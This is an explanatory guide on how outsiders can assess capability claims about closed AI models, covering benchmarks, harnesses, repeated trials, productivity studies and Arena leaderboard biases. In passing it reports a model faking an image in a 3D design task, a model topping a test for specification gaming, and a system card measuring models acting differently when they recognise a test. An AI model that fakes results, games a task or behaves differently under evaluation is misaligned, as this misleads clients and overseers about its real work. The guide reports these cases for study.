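# How outsiders can assess capability claims about closed AI models

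## What outsiders can and cannot see of a closed model

A closed AI model is one whose weights stay with its developer. The weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model, alter it and study its internal workings. Everyone else can use a closed model only through an app or a programming interface, which lets their own software send the model text and receive its replies. Some closed models are never made available outside the company. The strongest models of 2026, which come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are closed. Most of what the public hears about them consists of capability claims, which are statements that a model can do a given kind of task with some reliability, at some cost and with some amount of human help. Often readers learn only what the model can do, and not how reliably,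 at what cost or with how much help.

### A score of 41.3%

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

The index is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) built it from real freelance projects because progress on tests of knowledge and reasoning had left it unclear how much economically useful work AI could do. Scale AI, a data company, developed the index with the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Its page *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork, with a median working time of 11.5 hours and a median price of $200. They include making a 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a different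 stone and a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care firm. Human evaluators compare the model's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work. A score of 41.3% therefore means the model succeeded on about two projects in five.

To judge the claim, a reader would have to know:

- which checkpoint took the test (a checkpoint is one saved version of a model, and the version a developer tests may differ from the version it sells);
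- which harness it ran in, the harness being the software around a model during a test, which gives it tools, instructions and limits;
- how many attempts it had at each project, and which attempt counted;
- how much money and computing time it could use;
- how much human help it got, from a hint along the way to a person picking the best of several drafts;
- what the score stands beside: a professional, an older model or a rival, and whether they worked under the same conditions.

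Anthropic gives some of the test conditions on the page. The score comes from the setting it labels high effort, with safeguards on, and it refers readers to the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model, for the methods. The other conditions are worth looking up because the benchmark's conditions have already changed considerably while its name has stayed the same. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, when the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported on three newer models.

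| | Scale AI, October 2025 | Center for AI Safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | A command line or a graphical desktop, whichever gave the better result | The coding agents Claude Code or Codex CLI, with added control of a desktop and a second agent as critic |
| Spending cap per project | $30 | $50, but $150 for Fable 5 |
| Best score | 2.5% (Manus) | 15.8% (Fable 5) |

The critic in the newer harness checks each draft against the client's brief and sends it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found that this improves results and makes a larger budget produce better work. Fable 5, the top scorer, also had three times the budget of the others, which the center says is because the model costs more per unit of text. The sixfold rise therefore reflects both better models and better conditions, and nobody can tell from the scores alone how much each contributed. The number of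 projects has also varied. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gave Fable 5's score as 16.1% and said that US export controls had cut the run short at 218 of the 240 projects. If the model had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 14.6%.

Who does the judging matters just as much. The center built an AI judge, tuned it until it matched the human verdicts on older models, and then used it on two newer ones. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the rates were 18.8% and 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a judge could catch this only by opening the 3D file and checking the geometry.

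Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the institute's methods: rewording prompts, adjusting settings such as the randomness of the output, training the model further on similar tasks, getting round its safeguards, and building software around it. The institute says it is far from being able to claim that it gets the best performance a motivated user could. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Testers can also overstate a model's capability if they tune their methods on the same tasks they use for scoring, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks apart. A member of the public can reword prompts and write software, but can train a closed model further only where the developer offers that as a service.

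### What a query does not reach

The public can only query a closed model, which means sending it inputs and reading its replies. Anthropic can also inspect its own models by looking at the weights and the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer, and some of what it learns this way would be invisible from outside. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes an example from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state went through transcripts of behaviour tests, and a judge then rated how far the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The rating passed Anthropic's threshold in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A user who sees only the replies can notice such awareness only when the model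 mentions it. Inspection still leaves open questions for Anthropic, and cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changes what the model does.

Published documents fill some of the gaps in what outsiders can see. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that these documents rarely include enough detail on the exact test conditions, whether the conclusions hold elsewhere, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Some outside evaluators see more than the public does, on terms they agree with the developer.

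A query may also never reach the model named on the product. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how this affected independent tests of Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's software screened each prompt, and if it flagged one as touching on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or AI engineering, the user got either a refusal or an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8. In Claude Code, the switch appeared only in a separate log. The testing firm Vals AI therefore published two sets of scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the article reports that Fable 5 came second with 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, and 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The higher score is what a customer with the fallback switched on would get, and the lower is what Fable 5 achieved by itself. Neither measures what Fable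 5 would have scored if Anthropic had let it answer every question.

A closed model may have a less restricted version that most people cannot use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Several scores in the Fable 5.2 table are labelled as Mythos 5.2's, including 76.3% on a cybersecurity test, and Fable subscribers cannot reproduce them. Access can change quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that in under three months Anthropic had gone from allowing only a handful of organisations to use a model of this class to selling a safeguarded version to everyone.

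Outsiders cannot query a model that a company uses only internally. They have only the company's statements and whatever outputs it chooses to show. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover internal use as well, arguing that a model can do harm without reaching a customer.

### Four meanings of "can"

A claim that a model can do something may mean that it did it once. Anthropic reports that, before release, the new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. One success shows that a task is possible, which may be enough for a proof, but it is weak evidence about the next attempt. People hear about the successful try, and a model that succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance of at least one success in twenty tries.

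Repeated runs are needed to support a claim that a model is reliable. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Fable 5.1 on 21 programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building web applications. The model succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, which cost $75 in total, and passed 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. If each task had three runs, the task it never passed accounts for three of the five failures. The other two fell on one or two other tasks, so the model passed 18 or 19 tasks every time. The same results could therefore be honestly reported as 20 tasks if one success is enough, or as 18 or 19 if the model must succeed in every run.

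The July 2026 tests on the Remote Labor Index let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on a project, three quarters of the median price that a freelancer charged. It had 24 hours and could use a data-centre graphics chip when the task called for one. Those conditions are sensible for finding out what a model can do at its best, but most people don't work that way, and an ordinary user has a subscription and no critic agent. The research group Epoch AI tried models on tasks from its own office. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard Epoch sets for employees, though the two in the title lead its index of benchmark results. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, attribute such gaps to three habits: designers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier AI instead of people, they favour tasks that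 are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models to the test.

A claim that a model beats a named rival is about relative performance, so it can be true even if both models are poor. It depends on testing both under equal conditions, which is harder than it looks from a table of scores. On one cybersecurity test, Mythos 5.2 has 76.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber has 61%, but Anthropic notes in a footnote that each lab's scores are based on different tasks. The scoring method can also change which model ranks higher. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Fable 5.2 leads Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% when answers are graded against a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer contains. Opus 5.5 leads by 1800 to 1785 under Elo, a rating based on pairwise comparisons of the models' work.

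### How far one result should move a reader

Suppose a reader gives some claim one chance in five, which as odds is 1 to 4. A new result comes in. The useful quantity is the likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing this result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then takes one multiplication:

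new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If the result had an 80% chance of occurring when the claim is true and a 20% chance when it is false, the ratio is 4. Multiplying the earlier odds of one quarter by 4 gives even odds, or a 50% probability that the claim is true. A second result would multiply the odds again, but only to the extent that it does not repeat the first.

Much of what companies publish has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because they would have published it whether or not the claim being assessed was true. Anthropic introduces Fable 5.2 as its most capable model for technical work, and it introduced Fable 5.1 as its most capable model for coding and knowledge work. A developer can write such a line at nearly every launch. Suppose the claim is that the new model can keep a small firm's accounts unaided, and that the chance of reading the line is 95% if the claim is true and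 90% if it is false. The ratio is then 1.06, so even if the line is accurate, reading it raises the probability of the claim only from 20% to 21%.

The 41.3% score is stronger evidence because it could easily have come out lower, as Fable 5.1's did. How strong it is depends on the claim being assessed. Mowshowitz (2026), in the newsletter commentary *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, holds that the gain on the index "alone establishes" that the model can handle important tasks that were out of reach before. This seems right for performance under the index's conditions, provided that those conditions did not change between the two models as they had between 2025 and July 2026. The score is much weaker evidence that an ordinary user will notice the difference, since a generous harness and budget might produce it whether or not that user gains anything. Mowshowitz also writes that for most purposes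 Fable 5.2 will not be appreciably better than Opus 5.5.

Outsiders can use several kinds of evidence to assess a capability claim. Anyone with an account can try the model on their own tasks. Vote-based leaderboards rank models by which replies users prefer, and benchmark scores record how a model did on a fixed set of tasks. System cards and launch posts contain the developer's own tests and descriptions, while third-party evaluators run their own tests. People can check some results, such as a proof or a working program, without access to the model. Certain chips can produce a signed statement of exactly which software they ran during a test. Auditors, disclosure laws and company insiders can reveal how a developer tested its model and what it found.

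## Testing a model yourself

The simplest way to check a capability claim is to give the model a task and look at the result. One success shows that the model can do the task, provided the success is genuine. For example, a user who asks a model to turn a folder of receipts into accounts must be able to tell correct accounts from plausible but wrong ones, and must not have supplied the answer while correcting earlier drafts. The task should also be new, since a model can repeat a solution from its training data or the web.

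A failure is weaker evidence than a success, because it may have causes other than a lack of ability. The user may have worded the request badly or left the model on a low effort setting, which limits how much reasoning it does before answering. The model may have lacked a tool that the job needs, or the user may have had the cheaper of two models with similar names. Models also choose their words partly at random, so a model can fail at a task it completed before. Chance is the easiest of these explanations to quantify.

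### How many tries it takes

Failures count heavily against a claim that a model does a task reliably, but much less against a claim that it can sometimes do the task. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 0.7⁵, or about 17%, chance of failing five times in a row. Most people would give up well before the fifth failure and decide that the model can't do the task. But if the only alternative is that the model never succeeds, someone who started at even odds should still give it a 14% chance of having the ability after five failures. A model that succeeds 90% of the time would fail all five attempts in only one in 100,000 such tests.

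Shared screenshots also mislead, because people choose which results to post. A model with a 10% success rate has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once in twenty tries, whether one person makes all twenty or twenty people make one each. If twenty people try once each and only those who succeed post the result, their followers see none of the eighteen or so failures. The same selection applies to embarrassing failures. If 500 people put a question to a model that answers it correctly 99% of the time, the chance that at least one of them gets a wrong answer to post is 99.3%. Given enough users, both kinds of screenshot will exist for almost any model, so neither is much evidence of how often it succeeds.

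A model can pass every trial in a short test and still have a substantial failure rate. If its failure rate is *p*, it passes *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is roughly 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 20 trials without a failure, the bound is about 15%, and it takes about 300 to bring it down to 1%. The approximation slightly overstates the bound for very short runs. After ten trials without a failure, it gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%.

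Comparing two models takes more runs than most people expect. A model that passes seven out of ten trials could have a true success rate anywhere from 35% to 93% (the 95% confidence interval), so a rival that passes five out of ten may be just as good. If the true rates are 70% and 50%, a tester needs about 93 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

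This arithmetic assumes that every try has the same chance of success, which is reasonable for repeats of one task but not for a mixture of tasks. *EarthRecord* (2026), a study of AI agents that use satellite images to work out how land has changed, put 226 questions to each model three times. Its counts give these rates for two models from Anthropic and two from OpenAI:

| Model | Average single run | Right at least once in three | Right all three times |
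|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | 91% | 85% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 89% | 93% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62% | 78% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40% | 63% | 19% |

If GPT-6 Luna had the same 40% chance on every question, it would have been right at least once in three attempts on 79% of them and right all three times on 7%. The real figures are closer together because there are some questions Luna nearly always gets right and others it nearly always gets wrong. Running one task many times shows only how reliable the model is on that task, so finding out how well it performs a kind of work takes many different tasks.

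### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that a team at Google built around this difference between succeeding once and succeeding every time. The team gave 18 models 544 questions that most people would find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The team based its categories on widely shared social-media posts of models failing at elementary things, then wrote new questions. It kept a question only if at least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got it wrong in four tries and the failure would strike people as absurd. The questions form 136 families of four. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that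 each family has one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout.

The scoring rests on two measures. For a single question, pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four tries is right, and pass⁴ is the chance that all four are. If each try independently succeeds with probability *p*, then:

pass@4 = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴

pass⁴ = *p*⁴

When *p* is 97%, pass@4 is almost exactly 100% and pass⁴ is 88.5%. The team also applied both measures to whole families, so a model has to handle the variations as well as the repeats.

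The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and each got at least one right answer in every family. They averaged 85.8% on the family version of pass⁴. The highest score was 92.4%, which Faisal attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Smaller, faster models did much worse. Among twelve models from the three companies, family consistency went as low as 18.6%, although all twelve got at least 98.5% of the families right at least once.

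Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's ceiling, which is the hardest thing it can do in one try or the best of several, but don't show its floor, which is what it can be trusted to get right every time. The floor matters to users because a business that automates invoice processing, for example, needs the model to work on every invoice. If a model solves one problem but fails a near-copy, people are left unsure where they can use it at all.

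The argument is sound, but the figures are easy to misread. Most of the fall from 97% to 86% comes from requiring several right answers instead of one, as the 88.5% above shows, and isn't a sign of a separate weakness. The team also chose questions that had already tripped up some model, so the error rate on everyday requests is probably lower. However, it chose them using models from the first half of 2026, and newer models still failed some of them. For someone testing a model at home, the most useful result is the perfect score for getting each family right at least once. Whenever one of the top five models miscounted the mugs, it also got that question or a close variation right. Seeing one such mistake is therefore a good reason not to rely on the model for counting mugs, but it doesn't show that the model can't count them.

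### Prompts, settings, tools and skill

How much wording matters depends on the model and the question. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared models with people on survey questions. When it reworded questions about values, people gave matching answers about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models gave the same answer every time. Reordering the options had less uniform effects. On a question about interest in politics, reversing the options cut the share of people choosing a given answer by 4.4 percentage points. The share changed by 0.3 points for an OpenAI model and by 10.6 for a Mistral model. These figures are weak evidence of how rewording affects skill, because opinion questions have no right answer. But they show that a tester can't learn from one model how sensitive another will be.

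Raising the effort setting is worth trying before concluding that a model can't do a task, at least when the task involves text. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers, than with text and symbols, so it may not help a model that has misread a picture. A test report should state the setting used. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a LessWrong post comparing Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, says that all three ran at "xhigh". Someone who repeated the test on a default setting might get a worse result without either test being wrong.

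Tools can determine whether a model completes a task, because a model in a plain chat window may have no way to open a spreadsheet or run the code it has written. A separate figure for what tools add is hard to find, since scores such as those on the Remote Labor Index also reflect better models and bigger budgets. Google's exam leaves tools out so that its results reflect the model alone. ShellBench, released the same day, tests models and tools together. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ShellBench ran twelve models in five harnesses on chores such as reconciling expenses and booking venues. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, finished 62.5% of them. A user whose agent fails at such a chore can't tell whether the model or the software around it caused the failure without trying the model in another harness.

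Using a cheaper model can affect the results as much as anything the user does. In the satellite study, Haiku 5.5 was right in 62% of single runs and Opus 5.5 in 89%, yet a user of either might say they had tried Claude. Fable 5 switches to an older model for flagged questions, which could cause the same confusion about which model was tested.

Test results also depend on the user's own skill, including their knowledge of the subject. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* describes research at Harvard Business School on 78 workers who used AI for tasks outside their expertise. AI helped everyone equally in coming up with ideas, but people whose skills lay far from the subject did 13% worse than specialists at carrying them out. Someone who tests a model on work from an unfamiliar field may therefore be partly measuring their own limits.

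### Feeling faster and being faster

People can misjudge a model even when they use it for their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that measured this. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The programmers listed jobs that needed doing and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For each job, a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. They completed 246 jobs, averaging two hours each.

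Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Jobs actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts predicted even larger savings than the programmers did, with economists predicting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

We can't infer much about the models of late 2026 from the slowdown. The tools are nearly two years old, the programmers knew their projects very well, and the paper warns against applying the result to other settings or later models. Lack of practice may also have contributed, since only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison pointed out that the one participant with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience did work faster with AI, but one case can't establish that practice was the reason.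 The more lasting finding is that the participants, though experts in the work, misjudged AI's effect on how long it took by 39 percentage points. People who have just finished a job with AI never see how long the same job would have taken without it.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and abandoned its design the following February. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that a growing number of programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The pay had also fallen to $50 an hour, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each job had taken. In surveys, 30% to 50% of the programmers who did join said they had withheld the jobs they most wanted AI for. One participant finished none of the jobs randomly assigned to be done without AI.

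The resulting estimates were more favourable to AI than those from 2025, but too uncertain to be conclusive. METR (2026) had data from 57 programmers. For the ten who had also been in the earlier trial, AI cut the time taken by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 newcomers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR thinks that programmers probably did gain more from AI by early 2026, and that the trial understates the gain because it was missing the tasks and people that AI helps most. The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) sought to correct online claims that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to account for the missing tasks and people and estimated a 20% speed-up,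 using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a high figure.

The newest design doesn't require anyone to work without AI. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave every participant the same task of speeding up a program that trains a model, and randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the task was fixed, participants couldn't hold back awkward ones. The study also counted only the hours people were actively working, which avoids the problem of what they do while an agent is busy. However, the result covers only one task, and it doesn't show how either model compares with no AI.

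Self-reports remain much more favorable than trial results. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When asked about the value of their work, the median respondent reported a gain of between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work from two of them and is confident that both were exaggerating. The survey and the trials covered different people and tools, so the gap between their results doesn't measure exaggeration. But even a sincere claim that a model made someone ten times more productive is weak evidence.

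### What informal testing does well

Despite these faults, a person with an unusual job and a subscription to a model can learn things that published scores don't show. Because their tasks are private, no developer has tuned a model to them, and the tasks and their answers are unlikely to be in its training data. Many public benchmarks do appear in training data, a problem known as contamination. Hong's tests on Epoch AI's own office work had the same advantage. Pasting a task into a chat that the developer may use for training could remove this advantage when testing the next model.

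Specialists also catch errors that an answer key misses, including errors in the key itself. Humanity's Last Exam, after which Google's exam is named, is a well-known benchmark of expert-level questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of its physics questions and found that the official answers to 16 were wrong or physically impossible. A model that answered one of those 16 correctly would have been marked wrong, and a physicist trying the question at home could have seen why.

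Checking how a model reached its result can matter as much as knowing the subject. In the LessWrong test, models had to shorten the time it takes to train a small image-recognition network to 94% accuracy on one chip. According to the test's title, Fable 5 ranked first in both speed and specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. A tester who looked only at the training time would have recorded a success and missed the gaming.

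Large numbers of independent users are good at finding failures that no test designer thought of. Humanity's First Exam, from Google, grew out of failures that people had posted online. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is offering $50,000 in prizes, through a three-week public contest, for more tasks that leading models still fail. Failures that users find then need proper testing, since a collection of failures doesn't show how many successes went unposted. Google's team tested them by running each kind of question repeatedly on every model.

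### A protocol for a small test

A careful private test consists mostly of steps that keep testers from fooling themselves. Suppose a bookkeeper wants to know which of two models handles month-end accounts better.

1. Write down the tasks and the pass mark before running anything. Ten real jobs from past months would do, with their messy and outdated files left in. The pass mark might be that every total agrees with the filed accounts and that no entry is invented. Without a fixed mark, it is easy to forgive a near miss from a model that has made a good impression.
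2. Practise on other jobs. The bookkeeper can improve the prompt, raise the effort setting and connect the tools on a separate set of tasks, then freeze everything for the real test. Both models should get the same chance to improve.
3. Hide the names. A colleague can label the outputs with random codes, take out anything that gives the model away and shuffle them before the bookkeeper marks them, since people may favour a brand they already like. Adding a few sets of accounts done by a person shows whether the marking is too harsh or too lenient.
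4. Run every task several times, in a new conversation each time. Five runs of ten tasks on two models makes 100 outputs, which is a lot of marking, but fewer runs may not separate the models at all.
5. Log every run, including the ones that crashed or that seemed unfair. The log should hold the date, the exact model name, the settings and tools, the full prompt and output, the cost, and the time spent checking and correcting. The date matters because a developer can change the model behind a name without telling anyone.

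The bookkeeper should report each model's overall pass rate, how many of the ten tasks it passed at least once, and how many it passed every time. If a model passes all 50 runs, the 3/*n* rule puts its average failure rate on those ten tasks below about 6%. It might still fail as many as a quarter of new tasks of the same kind, because the sample for that estimate is the ten tasks, not the 50 runs.

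## Leaderboards built on users' votes

Arena, the best-known public leaderboard for AI models, pools comparisons from a crowd, whereas one person marking outputs at home might manage a hundred. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, was later renamed LMArena, and is now a company called Arena. In 2026 it reported an audience of more than 10 million people a month and a total of more than 82 million votes. Voters write their own prompts, so a developer can't simply train a model on the answers, as it could with a fixed test. But it can learn what voters tend to ask and what they like to read, and it can test many versions of a model privately before publishing a score. Most of the argument about Arena is over how much these two things help developers.

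### From a vote to a rating

In an Arena "battle", a user types a prompt and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The site reveals the models' names only after the user votes for the better answer or calls a tie, according to Contrary Research's *LMArena*. Arena discards conversations in which a user tried to make a model identify itself, which account for under 4% of votes according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. It also limits how often a very common prompt can count.

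Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank players in games and sports. Each model gets a single number, *R*, and the formula gives the probability that voters prefer model A to model B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Software then searches for the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable. Only the gaps between ratings matter, since adding 100 points to every model's rating wouldn't change any of the probabilities.

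| Rating gap | Chance that voters prefer the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 11 | 51.6% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

A model that leads by 50 points still loses about 43 of every 100 battles that don't end in a tie. Ratings also have sampling error. For a model facing opponents of similar strength, the standard error is about 347/√*n* points after *n* votes. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, and with 1,000 votes the 95% margin of error is about 22 points either way. Reducing the margin to 4 points takes about 30,000 votes. Arena lets models tie when their confidence intervals overlap, so a model listed first may share that rank with several others.

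The ratings are valid only if three conditions hold. First, the votes must be an unbiased sample of each model's performance, and they aren't if a developer runs several versions and keeps the luckiest. Second, preferences must be transitive, so that if voters prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. The formula relies on this to rank models that were never compared directly, and those rankings can be wrong when the prompts change. English prompts fell from over 80% of the total in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025, so a model that Arena retired early was rated on a different mix of questions from its successors. Third, chains of battles must connect all the models, and however the models are divided into two groups, each group must have some wins against the other. If models in one group never face models in the other, the votes can't show how far apart the groups are.

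### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh and colleagues (2025) tested how well Arena met these assumptions in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which drew on 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. Because Arena removes unreleased models from the data it publishes, the team looked for them by running 5,864 battles of its own between January and March 2025 and asking each anonymous model who had made it. In the weeks before Meta released Llama 4, 27 models on the main leaderboard identified themselves as Meta's, and the team found 16 more on the image leaderboard. It also counted ten private models from Google, three from OpenAI and none from a university. A model's account of its own origin is not fully reliable, and the timing probably makes Meta look more unusual than it was. Still, private testing was clearly routine. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, written around the site's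 second anniversary, counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside about 400 public models.

The study also found that a few companies received most of the data. Every battle sends a user's prompt to two developers' models, and both developers can keep it. The team estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% between them. In the team's sample, a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from Reka, a small startup.

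Arena also retired models unevenly. It listed 47 models as retired, but the team found that 205 had almost stopped appearing. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through, while the mix of tasks was changing, altered the ranking of the others.

Arena disputed much of this. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as it had room for, and that it showed the best models more often to improve users' experience. It also said that since January it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, which had worked with the study's authors, and that this was two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But the study's authors had submitted some of those nine models as experiments for the study, which weakens Arena's point.

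### What a developer gains by testing many variants

If a developer tests several equally good variants of a model and publishes only the highest score, that score will on average be too high, because the developer has picked the variant that happened to get the most favorable votes. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 scores exceeds the average by 1.54 standard deviations, the best of 27 by 2.0 and the best of 50 by 2.25. After 3,000 votes the standard deviation is about 6.3 points, so the published score would be about 10, 13 or 14 points too high, respectively.

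Arena estimates the gain at about 11 points for 50 variants and 3,000 votes, using a simulation that starts from real votes. The appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts it at about 18, using an approximation that gives too high a figure for 50 variants. Even 18 points would raise a model's chance of beating an equally good model from 50% to less than 53%. The gain from luck also shrinks as votes are added. If Arena keeps the 3,000 original votes and adds 27,000 new ones, a 14-point head start falls to 1.4.

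In practice the variants aren't equally good. Developers finish training with several candidates that have had different data or different tuning, and voters like some of them better than others. The study's appendix works through an example in which the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. The same arithmetic then gives these average gains, with 3,000 votes per variant:

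| Variants tested | Gain if all are equal | Gain if true ratings differ | Part of that gain that survives new votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 29 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 38 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 43 |

Most of the dispute is about the last column. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the study, accepts that some variants really are better but denies that this is a bias, since helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. Arena is right about luck, and right that the lasting gain reflects what voters prefer. But anyone using the leaderboard to measure capability needs to know why voters preferred that variant. It might reason better or just have a friendlier manner, and collecting new votes won't show which.

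Testing many variants may also be unfair to rivals that submit only one. With a true spread of 20 points, a developer that tests 27 variants ends up 38 points ahead of an equally good rival that submits one at random, and wins about 55% of battles against it. Most rivals, though, choose their submission using their own tests, and the better those tests predict the votes, the smaller the advantage.

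Singh and colleagues report two inconsistent figures for the gain in their own simulation. A summary of their findings puts it at about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text and appendix put it at about 50 points from 20. Only the second figure agrees with the rest of the paper. It corresponds to a spread in scores of about 27 points, whereas the first would require about 65. In its note, Arena criticizes a third version, 100 points from 20 variants, and objects that the team chose the spread arbitrarily. This objection matters for the 50-point figure too, because nobody has published the spread among the variants that large developers actually test.

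The team also ran two experiments on Arena itself. In one, it submitted the same checkpoint of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, under two names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. (Arena's reply gives the lower score as 1054.) Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about one time in four. The gap is ordinary noise, as Arena says, but it also shows that noise alone can put four other models between two identical ones.

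The other experiment used two variants of a larger Aya-Vision model, which scored 1097 and 1059. Equal models would differ by that much only about 3% of the time, so the gap probably reflects a real difference. It is about what we would expect if true ratings had a spread of 20-something points. However, one pair is very little evidence for an estimate, and Cohere already rated both candidates highly.

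### Training on voters' questions

On Arena, 7.3% of the prompts that reached Cohere's models in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, so a developer who has one month's prompts has a fair idea of what models will be tested on the next month.

Singh and colleagues tested how much training on Arena data might help a model. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of Arena data in the training mix. They then had GPT-4o compare each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users.

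| Arena data in training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. The improvement was specific to the kind of question Arena users ask.

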